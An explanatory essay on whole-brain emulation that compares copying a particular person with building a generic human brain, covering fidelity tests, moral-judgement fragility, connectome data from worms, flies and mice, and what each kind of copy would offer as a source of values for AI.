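# Emulating one particular person or a generic human brain: what can be built, and what each would offer as a source of values for AI

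## What would be copied: one person, or a working human brain

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Usually, the plan is to scan a brain in very fine detail, use software to turn the scan into a model of the brain's cells and connections, and run the model on a computer. If this works, the model responds to the world much as the original brain would have. Fiction writers call this "uploading". According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal, though models of worm and fly nervous systems already reproduce some of those animals' behaviour.

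Sandberg and Bostrom drew up the field's standard roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, and most later writers use their vocabulary. They had several uses for an emulation in mind, which call for different kinds of copy. A woman who wants a back-up of herself needs her own brain copied. A laboratory that wants to test a psychiatric drug needs a brain that works as human brains normally do, and it hardly matters whose. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a further hope, that AI systems built on the brain's architecture might be easier to align with human values. It is far from obvious which kind of copy would serve that purpose.

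### Emulation and simulation

Both words come from computing. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation reproduces the internal causal process behind the results, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom make the difference exact in a footnote. Take a system S with a state x that changes over time. A rule f gives the next state from the present state and the input I, and a rule g turns the state into an output O:

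x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system T has a state X and rules F and G of its own:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

T simulates S if it gives the same outputs, to within a tolerance, when it has the same inputs and nearly the same starting state (X(0) = x(0) + ε₂). The footnote expresses the tolerance as a limit on the difference between the two states, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁. T emulates S if F = f also holds, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition rules out a model that gives the right outputs only because its makers tuned the output rule G to compensate for incorrect internal workings.

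Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, so it simulates the writer. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. They did not test this, and how well such models do in practice would have to be measured. But their reasoning has a strong basis, because a diary holds far less information than would be needed to specify the state of the writer's brain.

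The footnote's definition, if applied strictly, would disqualify every model of a brain. Brains are very likely chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs have little in common. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave this way. They relax the definition because a living brain produces sensible thoughts despite constant random disturbance. If a model's errors are smaller than that disturbance, its behavior would be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done. An emulation of a particular woman therefore has to give answers she might have given, but it need not give the exact answer she would have given at a particular moment.

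A model can meet the condition on internal workings without resembling any particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by requirements that include the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the capacity of connections to change. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. They list personality separately, among the outputs that a simulation or emulation may or may not reproduce. A model that meets the minimum requirements may still be a poor match for the brain it was based on.

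### The ladder from parts list to person

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible achievements in a rough hierarchy.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with each component of the brain matched to an object in the model |
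| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | Normal human behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
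| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

The first three rows describe data, and level 3 is the first running emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom list level 6 for completeness but set it aside because nobody knows how to test for consciousness or survival. That leaves levels 4 and 5 as the serious targets.

A generic emulation, at level 4, produces the "full range of (human) species-typical emergent behavior and learning capacity". An individual emulation, at level 5, has activity "more similar to the activity of the original brain than any other brain", and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that people who knew an animal should be able to recognise it in its emulation.

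The level 5 criterion is weaker than it looks because it is comparative. With some eight billion people alive, a model could be closer to one man than to anybody else and still get a good deal about him wrong. Much of the criterion's strictness comes from the clause about memories and skills, and people could disagree about what counts as "most".

The generic target comes below the individual one, even though the procedure starts by scanning a particular person, because the copy can lose fidelity. On this route, a generic emulation is a copy of one person that has lost the details specific to that person. According to the online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* holds that a copy might come out close to the original person, humanlike without being a copy of any specific human, or humanlike only in performing some human tasks while being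 alien in other ways.

### How much detail a copy needs

No model includes everything, so the builders must be able to leave out the finest detail without spoiling the result. They can do this if small-scale events affect the larger scale only in some summary form that a simple rule can stand in for, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers meet this condition, so one can predict what a program will do from its bits and ignore the individual electrons. Nobody can predict the large eddies in turbulent water without following the small ones, because turbulence lacks scale separation.

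We don't yet know whether the brain has such a cut-off, or where it would be. Sandberg and Bostrom think it could be at the synapse (the junction between two neurons), with a simple rule replacing the chemistry inside, or at a smaller scale, where a model could track concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could treat whole clusters of neurons as single units. Experimenters have shown that stimulating one neuron can sway an animal's sensory decision, which is a reason to model neurons individually but doesn't settle whether molecules must be modeled individually too. If no cut-off exists at any workable scale, emulation is infeasible. The physicist Richard Jones, whom *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites, argues that emulation fails because a model would have to go down to molecules.

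The 2007 workshop used a scale of eleven levels of detail, running from abstract "computational modules" at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. These are separate from the success levels in the table above. The middle of the scale matters most:

- Level 2 connects whole brain regions according to a wiring plan common to the species.
- Level 3 tracks the average activity of neurons or groups of neurons.
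- Level 4, a spiking neural network, follows the firing of neurons and the changing state of their synapses.
- Level 5, electrophysiology, adds ion channels, voltages and currents within each cell.
- Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism.

Coarser models require more understanding of what the brain is doing, while finer ones require more computing power and data. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put the detail needed for emulation somewhere in levels 4 to 6. Two thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought early attempts might have to go as deep as level 8 or 9. John Fiala, who had introduced the scale, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain takes at least a spiking network, and others said at least level 5. It makes sense that individuality would set a minimum, because a model wired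 to a species-wide plan has no place to record how one person's brain differs from another's.

The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, several of them philosophers. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a much larger survey, of 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024, but it did not settle the matter either. 70.5% agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. Respondents gave no clear answer, however, on which physical features one would have to measure to read a memory out, from structures of about 500 nanometres down to the atomic details of single molecules.

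Two of the survey's questions were about emulating a particular individual. The first described a detailed structural map of one animal's brain, combined with recordings of brain activity only from other members of its species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that these data could in theory produce an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories. With recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62%. The difference overstates the effect of the recordings alone, because respondents to the second question also had to assume that the map reached whatever scale turns out to be critical. The median guess for the first human emulation was around 2125. Only 7% of the general neuroscientists and 12% of the memory specialists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues contacted replied.

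Neither question was about generic emulation, which presumably needs less. A generic brain's memories must be consistent with one another but need not belong to any particular person, so an error that swaps one workable synapse for another does no harm. How much less detail a generic emulation needs depends on facts that neuroscientists do not yet have. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

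### Four things "generic" can mean

So far "generic" has meant a working brain that matches nobody. Such a brain would be fully human, with a past and a temperament, but unknown to everyone. It might come from a blurred scan, or from a wiring diagram that engineers generate using statistical rules about how human neurons tend to connect.

People also use "generic" for an average of many brains. Something close to this exists for one animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*. Its original 1986 wiring diagram combines data from more than one worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues list it as a composite. Combining worms works because they have so few neurons, laid out so regularly, that an anatomist can find the same cell in each animal. Human brains share a layout of regions but have no such cell-by-cell correspondence. Averaging two people's synapses would be like averaging two novels letter by letter,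 and there is no reason to expect the result to work as a brain.

A newborn brain is generic in a different way, since it has not learned a language or formed opinions. It would have the learning capacity that level 4 requires but almost none of the adult behaviour. Somebody would have to raise it, with a body or a virtual substitute, over years of subjective time, and choose its language, company and lessons. The resulting adult would be a new individual, partly shaped by its makers' choices.

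Another possibility is a statistical model of a population, such as a language model trained on the writing of millions of people. It can estimate what share of them would agree with a statement. It doesn't copy any brain, so in the vocabulary above it is a simulation. It can also represent opposite opinions and how common each one is, whereas a single person usually has to settle on one.

A generic emulation of an adult brain would still have memories and opinions, even if they matched no existing person's. To show normal adult behaviour, it must speak some actual language, recognise some faces, know how to do some jobs and not others, and have a view on whether its neighbour treated it fairly. Deleting its memories of past events would not make it neutral, because people with severe amnesia still have habits, tastes and convictions. Anyone who takes values from a generic emulation is therefore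 taking them from a particular individual, and knows less about that individual than if the emulation were of a known person.

### What there is to build from, and what it is for

Three kinds of data might go into a copy. A brain scan records the physical structure that most neuroscientists believe holds a person's memories. Scanning at a resolution that shows synapses currently requires a dead brain cut into thin slices. A genome, the full sequence of a person's DNA, guides the brain's growth but does not record what the person later learned. A life record is everything stored about a person outside the brain, such as letters, messages, recordings, test results and interviews. Collecting a genome and a life record is cheap and does the person no physical harm, so it matters a good deal how much of a person they could reproduce without a brain scan.

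Here, an emulation would be used for value specification, which means stating what an AI should aim at, precisely enough for the AI to act on it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list this as one of three challenges in making very capable AI safe, along with getting an AI to pursue any given goal reliably and getting it to accept correction. Value specification is hard partly because people state their goals in terms such as "flourishing humans", while a machine's model of the world may contain only particles, or something stranger. Soares and Fallenstein show that this difficulty arises even for the goal of producing diamond, which a programmer can define by its arrangement of atoms, whereas nobody has a definition of flourishing. The machine must still locate atoms in a model that may describe the world in quite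 different terms.

Indirect normativity is a way round this, in which the designers specify a process that would work out the values instead of listing them. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of appealing to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which starts from the wishes of humanity as a whole. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise statement of a goal that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restriction. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

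An emulated human could carry out a process for working out an AI's values, or could itself be the AI. The study guide *Superintelligence 14* describes the second option as starting with a creature whose motives are already desirable and making it smarter, and adds that brain emulations would probably have human desires, at least at the start. Both uses depend on what kind of copy is possible and whose values it would carry.

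Could anyone rebuild a particular person from a genome and a life record, without scanning the brain? And does specifying an AI's values require that particular person, or would any human, or many humans, do?

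## How to tell whether an emulation is a particular person

To answer either question, testers need to decide in advance what counts as success, because almost any copy will resemble its original in some way. An individual emulation has to be more like one brain than like any other, but Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how to measure the likeness. Scanning currently requires a dead brain, so the original can't answer the same questions as the copy. People who want others to be able to check their copy will have to record their answers more than once while they are alive.

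### Judges who knew the original

An obvious test, which Sandberg and Bostrom call a personalised Turing test, is to let friends and family talk to the emulation. It passes if they can't tell its replies from the person's. An ordinary Turing test is easier, since the judge only has to decide whether a reply came from a machine or a human.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, gives a way to score such tests. If a fraction a of judges' choices between the original and the copy are right, the judges' advantage is |2a − 1|, and the copy's score is 1 minus that advantage. Judges who can only guess are right half the time, which gives the copy a perfect score of 1. The copy scores 0 if judges are always right or always wrong, because judges who are always wrong must also be able to tell the two apart.

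The score depends heavily on who judges. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed people one volunteer's real replies and machine-written imitations. Five strangers preferred some of the imitations to the real replies, while seven friends most often ranked the real ones first.

Even friends can be poor judges of who they are chatting with. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, recruited ten groups of three people who knew each other well. In each round, one player chatted by text for up to ten minutes with the other two, one of whom answered naturally while the other pretended to be that person. The judges picked the right one in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with guessing. On Brunet's scale, a friend doing an impression therefore scores 1 − |2 × 0.567 − 1|, or about 0.87, so a high score in a short chat is not much evidence of a faithful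 copy. The rules made judging harder, though, by requiring set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and banning the personal questions that would have exposed the impersonator immediately. A serious test would allow those questions and last much longer.

Judges sometimes reject the real person too. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), people chatted for three minutes with either somebody they knew or a model imitating that person, and they accepted the real person as human in only 70.5% of conversations. A perfect copy would presumably do no better, so the pass mark in a test like this should be the rate at which judges accept the real person.

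### The ceiling and the baseline

Questionnaires are easier to score than conversations, but a raw percentage means little by itself. If a copy gives the same answers as the original to 70% of questions, two other figures are needed to interpret that result. The test-retest ceiling is how often the person gives the same answers when asked again. The generic baseline is how often a model predicts the person's answers correctly using only information about people in general.

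Here is an invented example. A woman fills in a long questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and repeats 80% of her answers. A generic model gets 60% of them right and her emulation gets 70%. Measured against the ceiling, the emulation scores 70/80, or 87.5%, which sounds nearly finished. But the generic model scores 60/80, or 75%, without knowing anything about her. A better measure is how much of the distance between baseline and ceiling the emulation covers:

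(emulation − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline) = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 50%

So the emulation has captured half of what is individual in her answers.

These figures are close to real ones. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 adults questions from a large US social survey. When asked again two weeks later, the participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. Always guessing the group's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. That leaves a gap of about 20 percentage points in which a copy can show that it knows the individual.

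A program can score above the ceiling. Suppose that every question is yes-or-no, and that the woman gives her preferred answer with probability p each time. Two of her answers to the same question then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 80% when p is about 0.89. A program that always gave her preferred answer would match her 89% of the time, more often than she matches herself. A faithful emulation would vary its answers as she does and score about 80%. A copy that scores well above the ceiling is probably predicting her rather than behaving like her. The ceiling also depends on how long she waits before answering again, so the copy's answers should be compared with hers over the same interval.

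Outperforming the generic model is a weak test. An individual emulation should also match the woman's answers better than the people most like her do. A sister would be a harder comparison, and an identical twin harder still. If her twin, answering for herself, matches 66% of the woman's answers, the emulation's lead shrinks from ten points to four, and it covers only (70 − 66)/(80 − 66), or 29%, of the distance from 66% to 80%. If the twin matched 72%, the emulation would fail on this questionnaire, even though it still did better than the generic model. Twins would be especially useful for judging copies built partly from DNA, because a likeness that comes from the genes should show up in the twin too.

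### Comparing what happens inside

A copy can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and then go wrong when its circumstances change. If the copy is an emulation, testers can compare its internal activity with the original brain's, as well as comparing answers. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) suggest measuring how often neurons fire, how the gaps between firings vary, how closely neurons fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. They also suggest standard tests of memory, attention and planning, and questions about personal memories. Because the aim is to match the original, an emulation of a dyslexic man should also be dyslexic.

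Internal measurements can reveal faults that come from the software. For example, a program has to advance the model in small time steps. If the steps are too long, neurons fire in unison when they shouldn't, and the effect fades as the steps get shorter. But nobody can yet read the meaning of firing patterns in general, so an emulation whose firing statistics match the person's may still not have the same memories. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient.

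Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a further check that doesn't need the original. Researchers could build a "gold standard" model at the finest detail they can manage, simplify it step by step, and note when its behaviour starts to change.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, asks how one would tell an AI to scan a human brain and run an accurate enough copy. Chaos rules out an exact match, so he calls a simulation adequate if using it in place of the real brain loses almost none of the expected value. This definition depends on what people care about. A tiny skew in how the AI models serotonin might turn the copy into a psychopath, which would matter far more than most other errors of that size. He hopes for a simpler standard of "faithfulness" that would exclude such faults without anyone having to list them.

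He would also like the AI to check only small pieces of brain, perhaps up to two interacting columns of cortex, because repeatedly testing whole simulated brains might mean creating millions of people and killing them seconds later. But he points out that local checks can miss small errors that add up to a large one. If all the synapses released slightly too much serotonin, each could pass the check even though the brain as a whole had changed a great deal.

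If N synapses each have an error of size e, the errors typically add up to about √N × e when their directions are random, and to N × e when they all have the same direction. With the roughly 10¹⁵ connections that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate for a human brain, the second total is about 30 million times the first. Errors in a real brain would not simply add up like this, but limiting the error at each synapse is clearly not enough. Testers also need to check whether the average error across many synapses is close to zero.

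Commenting on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano proposed a standard based on behaviour. One AI builds the model, and the model is good enough if an equally competent AI finds it hard to tell from the real system by its inputs and outputs. This is like a personalised Turing test with a far better judge, and it allows for chaos. Its weak point is that the judge might not learn to notice every difference that matters. Christiano suspected that a powerful AI would probably find it easy to notice a really important difference, and that Yudkowsky would think this much too hard to count on. The answer depends partly on the data, because if a difference appears only in rare and extreme choices, even an excellent judge may never see an example.

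### Testing values separately

Moral judgement is a likely place for such a difference. A copy might remember the woman's wedding and make her kind of joke, yet disagree with her about whether to kill one person to save five, and her friends might not notice. Players in Wellyanto and colleagues' game mostly relied on word choice, typing habits and signs of sociability or conscientiousness, and rarely mentioned values. Yet people seem to think moral character is central to who someone is. Brunet cites five experiments in which people rated moral traits as more essential to identity than memory. He also cites a study of 248 people caring for patients with neurodegenerative disease, in which moral decline did more than memory loss to make patients seem like different people.

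An online essay, *Human Minds are Fragile*, uses this worry to argue against some forms of indirect normativity, those that rely on a simulated human to work out an AI's values. These plans assume that a human mind is easier to specify than the values themselves, but the essay argues that minds are just as easy to get wrong. As examples, it says that magnetic interference with the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, could create a would-be serial killer, that a little LSD can convince people they can fly, and that removing part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, makes people shockingly utilitarian.

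The medical literature supports the last example, but in a narrower form. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with this damage typically respond normally to moral dilemmas, such as whether to cheat on taxes, unless they would have to cause serious bodily harm themselves. When asked whether they would kill someone with their own hands to save several others, they say yes more often and decide faster than other people do. They also tend to judge actions by their outcomes and overlook intentions, which distorts their view of attempted and accidental harm.

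Emotion seems to be part of the explanation. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people whose skin shows a stronger emotional response to these dilemmas are less willing to endorse harm, and that the patients lack this response before endorsing it. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists studies that found the same shift after frontal brain injuries and in a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. The age of injury also matters. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour.

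Damage to the hippocampus, a region crucial for memory, can push moral judgement the other way. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that patients with this damage on both sides of the brain approved of sacrificing one person for others less often than the comparison group did.

So a fault in one part of an emulation could change its answers to a few grave questions without changing the rest. A questionnaire about everyday honesty would miss it. Testers should include dilemmas about personally causing harm and pairs of cases that differ only in what somebody intended. They also need the original person's answers for comparison. The studies are weaker evidence for the essay's claim that very small changes are enough, since these patients had substantial damage.

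One reader of the essay objected that even if many serial killers have amygdala damage, it doesn't follow that most people with such damage become killers. Another reader looked for studies of magnetic stimulation of the amygdala and found one about seizures in rats, but none about mood. A third said that magnetic stimulation can make a finger twitch or briefly stop someone speaking, but doctors are still bad at predicting how a given injury will affect a given patient.

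Christiano replied that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because observation will soon rule out a slightly wrong model if it behaves very differently from the person. This works for errors that affect behaviour somebody has observed, but less well for errors like the frontal patients', because few people ever have to decide whether to kill one person to save several, and ordinary records would contain no such decision. He also recommended using the modelled human only to point to a process, such as asking people what they want, which he considers a much less fragile target than a description of their values.

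The brain's tolerance of damage is another reason for optimism. In a 2014 interview with MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Koene said that another part of the brain can sometimes take over a damaged part's function after retraining, and that the brain uses redundant groups of neurons to keep its signals reliable. An emulation might therefore survive many scattered errors. Redundancy gives less protection against a bias that affects every synapse, because the backup neurons have it too. Retraining takes time and may restore an ability without restoring the person's original judgement.

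### How a failed copy gives itself away

A copy can pass some tests and still fail in ways that testers should look for:

- It may invent memories. Testers can ask about real events that relatives can confirm and the builders never knew about, mixed with plausible events that never happened.
- It may give average answers. When Park and colleagues gave a model only basic facts about each person, such as age and race, its answers varied only 70% as much as real people's. Questions on which the original disagrees with the majority are the most revealing.
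- It may drift over a long run. People change too, so Brunet would compare the copy's range of responses in similar situations with the original's own variation over the same length of time. He knows of no study in which judges followed a copy for weeks or months. Linssen and Koene suggest testing immediately after the upload as well, because losing a biological body could itself change someone's personality and goals.
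- It may do well on familiar questions and badly on new ones. To catch this, testers should keep whole topics away from the builders, since a copy can often work out one answer from another on the same subject.

### What a generic emulation can be tested on

A generic emulation doesn't have to match anybody, so some of these tests make no sense for it.

| Test | Applied to a generic emulation |
|---|---|
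| Ordinary Turing test | It can pass |
| Memory, language and reasoning tests | It can pass by scoring within the normal human range |
| Internal activity | It can pass by resembling healthy brains in general |
| Repeating its own answers | It can pass, but this shows only that it is consistent |
| Moral dilemmas | It can pass by giving answers that healthy people give |
| Personalised Turing test | No meaning, because nobody knew the original |
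| Share of individuality captured | No meaning, because there are no original answers to match |
| Checking memories against records | No meaning, though its memories should fit together |

The result for moral dilemmas matters most for value specification. Healthy people disagree about many of these dilemmas, so the normal range of answers is wide. Suppose a modelling error turns a forgiving person into a harsh one, and both outlooks are within that range. If the emulation is meant to be a particular person, testers could find the mistake by comparing its answers with the original's. In a generic emulation, the same change wouldn't count as a mistake, because no particular outlook was the right one. Tests could screen out a psychopath, but they couldn't show which of the many normal outlooks a generic emulation ought to have.

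## Building from a brain scan: what worms, flies and mice show

Nobody has scanned a whole mammalian brain finely enough to show its synapses, so most of the evidence on what a scan can supply comes from smaller animals. The best case is the fruit fly, for which researchers have complete maps of one female's brain and of one male's brain and nerve cord. A program built on the female map reproduces some reactions of living flies. But much of what went into that program came from other flies or from general rules about neurons, which matters a lot for copying a particular person.

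### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record the living animal's brain activity, partly to learn how its neurons behave and partly to check the finished model. Calcium imaging, which makes neurons glow when they are active, can follow many thousands of cells at once. But it usually takes one to thirty pictures a second, which is too slow to catch many of the pulses, or spikes, that most neurons use to signal. Electrodes catch the spikes but reach far fewer cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Few projects have recorded an animal's activity and then mapped the same animal's wiring, so modellers usually use recordings from other animals.

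After the animal's death, researchers preserve its brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the images need a resolution of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres. All the data at this stage come from one brain, which the slicing destroys.

Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. In 2018, a team that traced 120 fly neurons spent an average of 11.2 hours on each. The male map, which covers 166,700 neurons, took 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). That is about half an hour per neuron, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. The map still describes a single animal, and it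 has gaps. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that only 40.1% of the male's synaptic connections have a proofread neuron at both ends.

The next step is to give each cell its electrical properties, and here the scan is much less help. Electron microscope images show a neuron's shape but very little about the molecules that determine how strong its synapses are and how readily it fires. Philip Shiu and colleagues filled this gap with general rules when they modelled the female brain in 2024. (Shiu is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors.) They used more than 127,400 neurons from the map made by the FlyWire project. In simplified form, the effect of neuron i on neuron j in their model is

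w(i, j) = W × s(i) × n(i, j)

Here n(i, j) is the number of synapses from i to j, s(i) is +1 if neuron i excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the strength of each synapse, which is the same throughout the brain. The synapse counts come directly from the scanned fly, but the signs are inferred. Software predicted which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and a general rule then classed the neuron as exciting or inhibiting. The team chose W so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube reached about 80% of its maximum rate. Earlier experiments on other flies had established how this feeding circuit works.

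The team modelled every neuron as a very simple unit. Inputs push its voltage up or down, the voltage drifts back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. The constants came from earlier studies. The model leaves out direct electrical contacts between neurons and treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation. Its neurons stay silent until stimulated. Even so, 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments. For simple reactions like these, the wiring seems to matter more than the details of each cell.

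The last step is to attach a body. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu works, connected this brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body built by another team. According to Nexithon Technologies, the virtual fly walked, groomed itself and searched for food. But nobody had scanned the body of the fly that supplied the wiring, so the company had to infer which brain signals should cause which movements. Nexithon Technologies also reports 91% accuracy for the demonstration, but Shiu's team had already reported that figure for the brain model alone, so it is probably not a separate result.

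The new male fly map should help with the body problem. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) first described it in October 2025, and the final version followed in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, it covers a single male and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Modellers can therefore follow signals within one animal from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs.

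### How far each animal has got

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten maps | About 150 | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | About 80,000, once a second | Single circuits, such as the one that holds the eyes steady |
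| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 (female brain); 166,700 (male brain and nerve cord) | Complete | Roughly the top third of the brain, cell by cell | Whole brain with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, twice a second | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.05 cubic millimetres, 0.00009% of the brain | About 100 from a single probe | Human-sized networks with estimated wiring |

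Research on the worm suggests that a map of a brain's wiring is not enough to emulate it. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, but in 2024 BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced models, still covered fewer than half of the worm's neurons. Its developers matched five neurons to electrical recordings, extended the results to neurons with similar functions, and adjusted the synapses until the model's overall activity resembled a real worm's. The model can zigzag towards an attractive chemical, but it lacks most of the worm's other behaviours.

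A wiring map doesn't show all the ways neurons communicate. In a 2023 experiment, Randi and colleagues stimulated worm neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. A model built from the map alone would miss these chemical signals, even if the map were perfectly accurate.

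The zebrafish larva may soon provide a better test. Its brain is transparent, and one team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for about two hours before imaging the same brain for a wiring map. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the map to be ready in about a year. Researchers could then compare a model of nearly a whole vertebrate brain with the individual fish it came from.

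Something similar exists for a small piece of mouse brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. Software found 523 million synapses among roughly 120,000 neurons. By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The data are very useful for learning how structure relates to activity, but the piece is far too small to produce a mouse's behaviour.

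The human sample came from a patient's temporal cortex during surgery for epilepsy. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. It measures 1.05 cubic millimetres, and a typical brain measures about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

1.05 / 1,200,000 = 0.0000009, or about 0.00009%

The sample is less than a millionth of a brain. The figure of 0.00007% is roughly right, and 0.000001% is almost 90 times too low. The researchers identified about 16,000 cells in the sample and had fully proofread 104 of them when they released the data.

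Computers are closer to human scale than brain maps are. Lu and colleagues have run a network of 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They had no synapse-level map, so they estimated the wiring from brain images divided into 3-millimetre cubes, each of which would contain a very large number of neurons. Their network is as large as a human brain, but it doesn't copy any person's connections, and nobody has shown that it can behave like a human.

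### One particular fly, or flies in general?

Shiu's team tested their model's predictions on different flies from the one that supplied its wiring, because by 2018 other researchers had sliced and imaged that fly's brain. Almost any healthy fly will extend its feeding tube when it tastes sugar, so the 91% score is good evidence that the model works like a fly, but it can't show whether the model has any of the original fly's peculiarities.

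The same pattern appears in a zebrafish study. Vishwanathan and colleagues modelled an eye-movement circuit using about 3,000 neurons from one fish and compared the model with recordings from 20 others. It correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons responds to eye position. One animal's wiring can therefore reveal what is typical of its species, which is encouraging for generic emulation.

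In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared the FlyWire map of one female fly's brain with an earlier map of about half of another's. They sorted neurons into types and counted a connection wherever one type had at least one synapse onto another. Only 53% of the connections in the half-brain also appeared in the FlyWire brain. The overlap between the left and right sides of the FlyWire brain was only a little higher, at 59% to 61%.

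The low overlap comes mostly from weak connections. A connection with a single synapse in the half-brain had a 42% chance of being found on a given side of the FlyWire brain, while one with more than ten synapses had a chance of over 90%. These strong connections are only 16% of the total but contain about 79% of the synapses. This probably helps explain why a model of one fly can predict the reactions of others.

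Strong connections still vary in size. Connections with 30 synapses in the half-brain averaged 29 in the FlyWire brain, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13. Some of this is measurement error, since software misses some synapses and marks others that don't exist. Schlegel and colleagues estimate that such errors could account for 65% of the variation in connection strength between the two sides of the FlyWire brain, and for nearly all of it among the weakest connections.

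The connections that differ most between flies are also the ones that a scan measures least reliably, which is a problem for emulating an individual. A somewhat inaccurate scan could preserve most of what flies have in common but lose much of what distinguishes one fly from another, leaving only a generic emulation.

Memory is a particular concern. Flies need a large group of neurons called Kenyon cells to store memories. The FlyWire fly has 2,597 of them on the right side and 2,580 on the left, while the other female has 1,917 on the one side that researchers mapped. The wiring that carries smell signals to these cells is largely random. Filling a gap here with average wiring might produce a working memory system but would be unlikely to restore what the original fly had learned.

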